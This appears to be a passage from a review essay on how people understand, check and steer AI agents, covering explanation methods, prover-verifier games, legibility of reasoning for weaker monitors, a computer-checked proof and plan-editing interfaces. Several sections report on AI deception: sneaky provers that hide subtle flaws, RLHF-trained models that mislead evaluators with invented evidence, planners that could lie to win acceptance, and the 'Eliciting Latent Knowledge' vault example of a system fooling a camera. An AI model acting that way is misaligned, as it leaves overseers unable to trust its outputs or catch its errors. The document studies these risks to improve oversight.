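In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to it. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams of three to seven boxes each. Each group saw the tool fail at one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success.

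The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) and errors on complex ones (25 cents), although the researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more.

The number of errors also had a surprisingly small effect. To maximize average earnings, someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just shown should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Anthis and colleagues observed a drop of only 6 cents. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Even so, the bids suggest that people used only part of the evidence they had just seen.

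Anthis and colleagues propose that how much people rely on a tool depends partly on how clearly they see where it fails, and that a clear pattern of failures can make up for being unexpected. People rely on calculators, for example, even though a person who could do only arithmetic would be very strange. Marvin's results fit this idea, but the evidence is thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

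People also have a picture of how an agent will read their instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to write a brief for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague a "compass", a goal with room to explore, but gave the AI system "railway tracks", including step-by-step instructions, selected background material and compulsory check-ins. One participant, who assumed an AI system would "just steamroll right ahead", required it to report daily and ask whenever it was uncertain. Participants believed the AI could take in almost unlimited material but could not infer what they meant or decide what mattered most.

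Nobody ran the briefs, so the study doesn't show whether these people's beliefs about the agent were right. Someone who underestimates an agent may spend hours writing detailed instructions it does not need, while someone who overestimates it may leave out a step as important as the biologists' average for each fly.

Experience with an agent may not correct a person's wrong picture of it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) argues that people who see human qualities in a language model can keep seeing them despite contrary evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more.

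### Agents without an explicit model

Model reconciliation compares two lists of facts. A rescue robot can have such a list because programmers use a planning language to describe each action, what it requires, and the time or other resources it takes. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, none of them labelled as the time it takes to cross a corridor. A reader could reasonably object that an agent built on a language model has no list to compare with the user's.

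However, many of the facts a user needs are in the software around the language model, where tools, permissions and spending limits are set explicitly. In the leaf-chart example from the 2024 paper by Bansal and colleagues, one such fact was that the code tool had no internet access. This explains why ChatGPT did not chart the real data, but not why it made up a substitute.

For the learned part, Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to build an approximate model from the outside. The user supplies some concepts, such as "the door is locked", and a program learns to recognise each one in the agent's situation. The program then uses repeated trials to estimate which concepts must hold for an action to work. Because it can misrecognise concepts, the method gives a confidence level with each explanation. It can also learn new concepts if the user's are not enough. The model summarises only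 the situations the program has sampled, so it may not hold in unfamiliar ones.

Kim and colleagues propose that the language model keep track, during conversation, of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and adapt its explanations so that the user forms a better picture of it. They concede that this approach could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that examining the model's internal workings may suit high-stakes cases better.

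The proposal also requires a good estimate of what the user believes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) tested models in rock, paper, scissors, a game that rewards working out what an opponent expects. Agents running GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, formed accurate beliefs about their opponents at every level of "I think that you think" tested. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the link between what models represent about others' beliefs and the actions they plan is brittle. If asked, an agent might correctly answer that the commander has not heard about the rubble, yet still climb the stairs without mentioning it.

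### People who know different things

An explanation that satisfies one person may leave another puzzled. Suppose a second commander thinks that the corridor is clear and also that the staircase has collapsed. This commander needs one more fact than the first, who needed only one. The original method assumes that the agent knows the person's model, so it does not help if the robot cannot tell which commander is watching.

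*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes later research by Sreedharan on explanations that work for a set of possible user models. The robot would give both facts to either commander, even though the first needs only one of them. But if there are many possible misunderstandings, such an explanation could be as long as the ones that reconciliation was meant to shorten.

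In the 2021 paper, the planner instead compares its plan with the alternative the person asks about. If the commander asks "Why not the corridor?", the planner finds the best plan that uses the corridor and reports that it takes 18 minutes instead of 10. The planner doesn't need to estimate what the commander believes, but the commander has to think of the question.

An agent can also adapt to each person as it works. The 27 people who played the rescue commander seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations far more readily, so a single value of α would probably suit neither well. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), a dialogue agent that adapted to users' mental models had a higher share of successful dialogues and higher usability ratings than agents that did not adapt.

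### Explanations that satisfy without being true

The commander would accept the staircase just as readily if the robot falsely reported that the corridor was on fire. This explanation is as short as the true one and makes the robot's plan look best too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* rules it out by also requiring every change to the person's model to agree with the agent's own. The paper notes that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that are untrue according to its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues show how the same tools can generate lies and discuss how some lies might benefit a team.

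Even a well-meant lie can spoil later decisions, since a commander who believes the fire is real may keep a medical team out of the whole wing. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) draws a more basic objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together only if their plans fit together. In Cila's example, two flatmates clean their living room, and one wants to use only ecological products. If the other secretly adds chemicals to the bucket, the two are not collaborating in Bratman's sense, even if the floor gets clean. By that standard, an agent that lies to get its plan accepted is not collaborating either.

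A true explanation can also leave people with a misleading picture. The 2017 reconciliation paper gives the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who expects it to pick up a block and drive off will wonder why it tucks in its arm. Learning that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make sense of the plan. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, the robot will seem to have skipped a step.

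A sturdier explanation gives two facts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then still look best whatever else the person learns from the robot's model. In block-stacking tests where the two models differed by ten facts, the smallest explanations that worked had two or three facts, and the sturdier ones had three to five. Even the smallest explanations can be slow to find. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed by three facts and almost two hours when they differed by ten.

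Both kinds of explanation can be false if the agent's own model is wrong. If the robot's sensors register thick dust as rubble, its explanation will match its model, and the commander will come to share the mistake. In the fly experiment, the biologists had the better model of the task, so the agent's model needed correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to respond to an explanation by trying to change the agent's model instead. To decide whose model to change, the commander needs evidence, such as a photograph of the corridor, as well as an explanation.

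## Outputs that a person can check

A photograph of the rubble would let the rescue commander check the robot's claim without knowing how the robot plans a route. Agents' outputs are rarely so easy to check. The fruit-fly file, for example, was a table of plausible numbers. Someone who receives a program or a long report from an agent may need hours to check it.

Checkability is how reliably a given checker accepts an agent's correct outputs and rejects its incorrect ones. The checker may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, and an output that is easy for one to check may be practically impossible for another.

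### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Computer scientists call the two halves of this definition completeness and soundness. The terms come from research on interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as exchanges in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct output, and sound if it rejects every incorrect one, including any designed to get past it.

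Real checkers reject some correct results and accept some wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and its user accepts 95 per cent of the correct results and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The user accepts 78 results, of which 2 are wrong. Now suppose the agent's errors are all of a kind that the user misses 90 per cent of the time. The user accepts 94 results, of which 18 are wrong, even though the agent is as accurate as before and the user is as careful. A checker's record on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they will catch other kinds.

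A person can check some outputs without knowing how the agent produced them. If an agent reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. The multiplication doesn't show whether the agent tried every prime number in turn or looked the answer up. It also doesn't explain why the number splits this way, which is easier to see by writing 8,633 as 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). Multiplying is enough for someone who only needs the factors, but the squares are more useful to someone who wants a method to try on other numbers.

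### A game between a prover and a verifier

Developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check. The best-known method comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that built on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. Kirchner and colleagues call text legible if a reader can check it, whereas Dragan and colleagues used the word for motion that reveals a goal. The OpenAI researchers hoped that if a large model learned to write solutions that a small model could check, people would find them easier to check too.

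The large model, called the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The small model, called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

Each round begins with a fresh copy of the verifier. The researchers train it on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They prompt the prover to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half, where being sneaky means writing a convincing solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The next round's verifier also trains on these new solutions, so a trick that fooled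 one verifier is less likely to fool the next.

In the theoretical version of the game, *c* is 1 if a solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and *v* is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The verifier's reward is

−½ × (error on the helpful solution) − ½ × (error on the sneaky solution)

where the error is zero only when *v* equals *c*. The prover's reward is

½ × *r*(*v*, *c*) for the helpful solution + ½ × *r*(*v*, 1 − *c*) for the sneaky solution

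The function *r* can take many forms, but it has to meet two conditions. It must always give a higher reward to a solution that fits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) than to one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit the role, it must give a higher reward to those the verifier scores higher.

Kirchner and colleagues changed the prover's reward for the actual training. The verifier scores a batch of solutions to one problem, and any solution that scores at or below the batch's average earns −1, whether or not its answer is right. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it fits the prover's role and loses the difference if it doesn't. The helpful role calls for right answers and the sneaky role for wrong ones, so a wrong solution that scores 2 points above the average earns −2 in the helpful role and +2 in the sneaky one.

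Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, in which a solution received the verifier's score if it fitted the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. This reward worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

A theorem connects the game to checkability when the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then responds as profitably as it can. The game is then at equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, a sneaky prover would switch to that solution and the verifier would lose reward. A verifier that anticipates this must give wrong solutions no credit.

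The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. It allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns solutions to problems, while a real language model can follow only some of those rules and its output is partly random. The proof also assumes that the verifier can avoid all errors, which a small model may be unable to do. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so a table of averages copied from one fly would count as correct if the numbers came out right.

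### What people could check, and the accuracy it cost

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimised for correctness as on less optimised ones.

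People judged solutions faster and more accurately with each round of prover-verifier training. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracy as about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. OpenAI's summary describes the helpful prover's improvement as half that of the prover trained only for correctness, which implies that both started at roughly 40 per cent.

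The sneaky solutions changed too. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. Two rounds later, a sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in this later solution was all correct, so a reader could catch the error only by going back to the question.

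The study gives good evidence that people could check honest attempts more easily, but hardly any that they could reject sneaky solutions. The main test used the helpful prover's own mistakes, which weren't designed to deceive. Only a 10-person pilot used sneaky solutions, and participants' accuracy fell as the rounds went on. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

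The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover made training unstable and led to weak, badly written solutions. One as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Nobody knows how a person supervising a far more capable agent would compare with these verifiers.

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that much of the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check might be avoidable if one model solved the problem and another wrote it up. Kim and Lee tried this two years later. Their "translator" rewrites the solver's work for the verifier and has to keep the solver's answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions got 56.9 per cent. A version of the original method got 22.3 per cent in the same setting. Kim and Lee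 note that the prover in that version could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps its mistakes, which here occur in more than 40 per cent of cases. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making a wrong answer convincing. Their definition of completeness also doesn't require the model to be right every time, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable answers to others. This definition suits agents better, because a user gains a lot from being able to tell which results to throw away. But a translation is written for the checker and may not match how the solver reached its answer.

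More recent studies apply the idea when people use a model rather than during its training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs two existing models, a prover and a verifier, without special training and uses their exchange to decide whether to report an answer or abstain. It offers no formal guarantee, because either model may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the verifier a person, who may also make mistakes.

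### Training for approval

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the game that rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. A model trained to win a checker's approval can end up exploiting the checker's weaknesses, even when the checker is a person.

Many developers train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected people's ability to spot errors. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge programs written to solve coding problems or answers to questions about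 long passages.

After the training, the models were better at persuading participants they were right but no better at the tasks. The reward had unintentionally produced something like a sneaky prover. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs. Some answers to the reading questions cited selective or invented evidence. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the participants wrote for them.

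The models were small by current standards, and participants with more time might have caught more. Still, the result suggests that how often a user accepts an agent's work is an unreliable measure of its quality, because acceptance can rise either when the work improves or when the user's checks become less sound.

The prover-verifier game avoids this problem by rewarding correct answers as well as convincing ones. This requires an answer key, and developers often rely on human approval because no answer key exists.

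### When the reader is a weaker model

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) asked how useful that reasoning is to weaker models, which developers often use to monitor stronger ones. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on datasets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests.

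Their measure, transfer utility, tests how well a weak model can finish a strong model's reasoning. They give the weak model the problem and the opening part of a correct trace from the strong model, then repeat the test with longer and longer openings. First-order transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over these lengths. A trace scores about 0.7 if the weak model fails until it has seen 30 per cent of it and succeeds from then on, and about 0.1 if the weak model needs 90 per cent.

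A trace that opened with "the answer is 5" would score very well, even though it contains no reasoning to follow. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured second-order transfer utility, which is how evenly the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread along the traces. When they recalculated the first-order scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer appeared, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

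Models that were more accurate on the tasks tended to leave reasoning that helped weaker models less (the correlation between accuracy and first-order transfer utility was −0.39). Longer traces tended to help more (the correlation between trace length and transfer was +0.68).

Accurate models can leave helpful reasoning, and the link between accuracy and transfer utility is looser than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, and came 11th of 12 on first-order transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70 per cent, came 1st and 3rd on utility. The correlation across the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17.

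Transfer utility matters for checking only if it predicts whether a weak model can spot mistakes, and in mathematics it did. Phi-3-Mini, one of the weak models, solved only 21 per cent of the mathematics problems unaided. On problems that most of the strong models had failed, it flagged 81 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces but only 35 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, Phi-3-Mini judged traces barely better than chance, and transfer utility did not predict whether weak models could spot mistakes once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. A reader can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but can't catch a misstated chemistry fact from the trace alone without already knowing the fact.

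People may not find the same traces legible as small models do. A small model can easily process a long trace, but a person has to stay attentive throughout. The traces from OpenReasoning-32B, which came second on transfer utility, averaged 5,716 tokens, against 686 for Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh. Most users would rather check the shorter ones. Continuing reasoning is also a different task from finding a mistake in it, and a person may know things about the subject that a small model doesn't. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people. Kirchner and colleagues found that training against a small model helped human readers, but only on grade-school mathematics.

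Roytburg and colleagues also looked at two models that predict which answers people prefer. On problems that all 12 strong models had solved, the preference scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Training a model on such scores is therefore unlikely to make its reasoning more legible as a side effect.

### A proof that a computer checked

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of an output that is easy to check and hard to read. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It sets a tight limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the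 Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, no prover can get an invalid proof accepted, however clever or dishonest it is. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how a proof was checked without anyone having to read its 17 million lines. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors.

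A kernel confirms that a proof establishes its stated conclusion, but not that the conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to read the theorems. An expert could make that judgement because there were only five statements to compare with the mathematics.

Mathematicians could use the result immediately. For example, the guarantee for Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers depended on a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved that form too, so the guarantee is now unconditional, and people can rely on it without understanding the proof.

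But the proof is hard to understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". No paper accompanied the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted to making the proof so long partly as a joke, and expected most of it to be unnecessary.

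On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. Six kernels accepted it. They also posted an edition meant for reading, and it was longer, at about 300,000 lines, so the shortest text was apparently not the clearest, as with the reasoning traces.

Rubinstein also wrote a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader could follow the overall argument but would still need the Lean code for essential parts of it.

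*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so a text that gives them no insight does not qualify. That definition is too strict, since mathematicians can be surer of this theorem than of many that they accept from published papers. But the lack of insight is a real loss, because someone who wants to extend the method to other functions still has to extract its ideas from the code. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao had already called for mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion", the work of explaining and refining results.

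Users can rarely check an agent's work as rigorously as Lean checks a proof, because few everyday goals can be stated exactly. A formal check saves people from reading the work, but it makes any gap in the stated goal, such as the biologists' unstated average for each fly, more harmful.

### When every check looks good

Sometimes no available check would reveal that something is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates the vault's machinery, and its owner judges the results by watching a camera. If the system's actions let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, the owner would see what looks like the diamond and approve.

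Watching the footage more carefully would not help the owner, because it looks exactly as it would if the diamond were safe. Adding cameras would help only until the system found actions that fooled those too. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could count the errors their participants missed, but the vault's owner has no correct answers to check against.

The system may still contain the missing information, because it may have to represent the theft in its internal calculations to predict what its actions will do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a "reporter", a component that reads those calculations and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

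If developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, a reporter that translates what the system represents about the diamond would do as well as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage misleads people, and people cannot label those cases correctly. Developers could favour whichever reporter is simpler or needs less computation, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe situations in which that would select the one that predicts what a person would believe.

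"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about finding a method that would work even in the worst case, so its example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the wrong reporter. Most agents' mistakes, including the fly substitution, are much easier to uncover than the theft. Even in the vault example, the owner could send someone to open the case and pick up the diamond, which would reveal the theft unless the system had prepared for that visit too.

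## Plans that a person can read and change before work starts

Some mistakes that are hard to find in an agent's finished work are easy to find in its plan. If the agent in the fruit-fly experiment had shown the biologists a planned step such as "use the speeds of the fly with the clearest track", they could have corrected it in one sentence before any code ran.

A shared plan is a list of intended steps that the person and the agent can both see and that the person can change. Researchers call agreeing on this plan co-planning. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for doing it. A run can last for hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less effort than redoing the work. The person may also know something that the request left out. For example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon.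 The request is clear, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. Once the work starts, the user can compare the agent's actions with the plan and so doesn't have to watch all of them.

### From a request to an accepted plan

Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft system that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its orchestrator, the component that plans the work and directs the other agents, first checks whether the request is clear and asks a question if it is not. It then lists the steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for a file of the latest papers on a topic, for example, one step has a web-browsing agent find the papers and another has a coding agent put their titles, authors and dates into a table. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat or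 request a new plan, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues tried the system with 12 people, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Three found that the system did not apply some of their changes. This may be worse than not being able to edit the plan at all, since the user will assume that the changes were applied.

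A separate test shows how much a person's knowledge might add. Working alone, Magentic-UI answered 30 per cent of 162 research questions correctly. It answered 52 per cent correctly with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the plans, but it also helped when the system got stuck and answered questions the system had left unanswered, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

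Coding tools now commonly have a plan mode, in which the agent plans but does not yet act. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline in June 2026. In all four, the agent can read but not change the user's code while planning, asks clarifying questions, and marks its progress through the steps once work begins. VS Code and Cursor also keep the plan on display. None of the four lets users edit the steps in place or run only some of them.

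Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft built a Plan Mode for Excel that allows both. In their example, a user named Khushi asks for a household budget. The agent asks about the time period, her sources of income, and charts, and she skips the question about charts. The agent never repeats a skipped question, but if it needs an answer, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan. Khushi deletes a category for debt payments, asks for a chart after all, and runs the first four steps to see whether the budget is taking shape. Plans have at most seven steps of one sentence each, with no low-level detail.

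In early versions, a single agent did both the planning and the work, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning. The researchers then gave the planning to a second agent that had no editing tools. Users of the final version could therefore rely on the planning agent not to change the spreadsheet, even if it misread its instructions.

### What changed when spreadsheet users planned first

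In February 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested the prototype with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each person did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, where an agent running on the same language model started editing immediately. Some built a personal budget and a schedule, and others picked a holiday and a film from large datasets.

Participants expressed about the same number of distinct requirements per task in both modes (6.5 in Plan Mode and 6.4 in Act Mode), but they expressed them earlier in Plan Mode. In that mode, the agent asked 99 questions and participants directly answered 88. Including additions and changes, 44 per cent of requirements in Plan Mode came as answers to questions, and 14 per cent came after participants had seen the agent's edits, compared with 41 per cent in Act Mode.

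Participants added few requirements after reading a plan, an average of 0.7 per task, compared with 4.1 in answer to questions. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan at all, two edited the steps directly, and six ran only part of a plan. But 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

Tasks took longer in Plan Mode than in Act Mode (10.4 minutes versus 8.8), but participants spent fewer turns refining the result (1.4 versus 2.2) and the model generated about a third less text. The final workbooks were similar, although budgets made in Act Mode had more tables (a median of 10.5 versus 4.5) and only slightly more kinds of content. 22 participants were very satisfied with their Plan Mode spreadsheet, and 23 were very satisfied with their Act Mode one.

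However, when participants compared the two tools, they preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. They preferred it more strongly when building a spreadsheet than when analysing data. Nine people who tended to state many requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that controls can be valuable even when people don't use them. That may be right, but the tutorial could have influenced the ratings, because it demonstrated Plan Mode's controls and had no similar ones to show for Act Mode. The tasks also had no single right answer and took about ten minutes, so misunderstandings were easy to fix afterwards. A plan is more useful when the work takes a day or the agent might delete something.

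The results suggest that most of the benefit came from the agent's questions. This is also a weakness, because an agent asks only about choices it has noticed. An agent that saw nothing odd in using one fly for the whole group would not have asked the biologists about it. The biologists would have had to spot the problem in the plan themselves, and most of the spreadsheet users accepted the first plan they saw.

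### Plans that look right

People readily accept wrong plans too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Its plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plans, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither.

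In the groups that could not edit plans, 79 to 97 per cent of participants said they trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result, compared with 81 to 97 per cent for each correct plan. One participant who left most of the flawed plans unchanged explained that "they looked fine". Those plans were well organised and covered most of what the task required.

One task required two currency exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. Nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result. Among those who could edit it, only 10 to 13 per cent did, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

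Editing also damaged some good plans. In a task about setting alarms, the original plan was correct, and the agent succeeded about 92 per cent of the time when participants could not edit it and 78 per cent when they could. Across all six tasks, being able to edit plans made no significant difference to success.

Newer models produce far fewer faulty plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had several models plan answers to 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 plans that were faulty or that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced five. When only one plan in 40 is bad, readers have less to catch, but they may read less carefully after seeing many good plans.

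### Ways to change a plan

He, Kim and colleagues also studied how people repair a plan. Their system, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for an agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common sense, and the arrows show which results each subtask needs.

The researchers classify changes to a plan in three ways. A user can describe the change in words for a language model to carry out, or edit the diagram directly. The change can apply to the whole plan or to a selected part. It can also be low-level, such as adding one arrow, or high-level, such as splitting a box into two or merging several boxes.

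Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory repaired flawed plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Ten inspected and tidied a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. They typically described a broad change in words and then fixed details by hand. Nobody preferred manual editing overall, but people trusted it for small repairs because they knew exactly what would happen. One participant compared regenerating the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

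Of the 178 messages participants wrote, 169 prescribed a change, such as splitting a particular box, and only nine described a problem and left the solution to the planner. Most participants knew language models well. A user who can see that a plan is wrong but not how to fix it would need a planner that responds well to a description of the problem, and the study offers little evidence on whether planners do.

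AMBIPOM's more advanced tools, for targeted rewriting and high-level edits, made the work feel easier but did not improve the results. Participants reached the right answer in 64 per cent of tasks with these tools and 71 per cent with a basic version of the system. They also checked less as they tired during the session.

Rewriting the whole plan may be less risky than feared. In a separate test on 1,150 deliberately broken plans, it left 97 to 100 per cent of the unrelated steps unchanged. On mathematics problems, the rewritten plans produced the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the planner saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 66 per cent when it saw the whole plan but rewrote only that part. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the instructions for whole-plan rewriting identified the steps by number. Still, a local repair can easily go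 wrong if the planner doesn't know what the rest of the plan requires.

People can also change a plan between steps, once they have some results. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could not do this, even if they noticed halfway through that a step was missing. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for researchers in which planning and work alternate. The user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves, runs one or more steps, corrects the results and edits what comes next. If a user changes "find key papers" to "find prominent authors", a later step that searches for similar papers no longer makes sense, so the system replaces it.

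Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window with the same agent on questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it towards something helpful, and gave the chat a 3. Ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week and assigned more of the steps to themselves than they had in the lab, especially deep reading and working out what was new about an idea.

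### Plans as resources for action

Researchers argued about planning ahead long before language models. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) contrasts two views of plans. In the first, which was common in cognitive science, a plan comes before an action and prescribes it in as much detail as one likes. In the second, which Suchman defends, action depends on its circumstances, and a plan is one resource people use to work out what to do rather than something that controls what they do. Suchman argues that no one can fully settle what instructions mean in advance, because their meaning depends on the situation and no one can list everything about a situation that might matter.

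In one *Plan-Then-Execute* task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but one step left the agent to choose an itinerary, and it often chose one that conflicted with the request. The agent succeeded in at most 6 per cent of cases when it acted alone, and in about 22 per cent when participants could approve or change its actions. Many of Cocoa's users also discovered what they wanted to know only after seeing the first results.

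Software can hold an agent to a plan much more strictly than a person would follow it. In the currency task, the agent never made the second exchange because the plan had no separate step for it. A human assistant with the same plan would almost certainly have made both. Strict control made the result worse here, which supports Suchman's view of what plans are good for.

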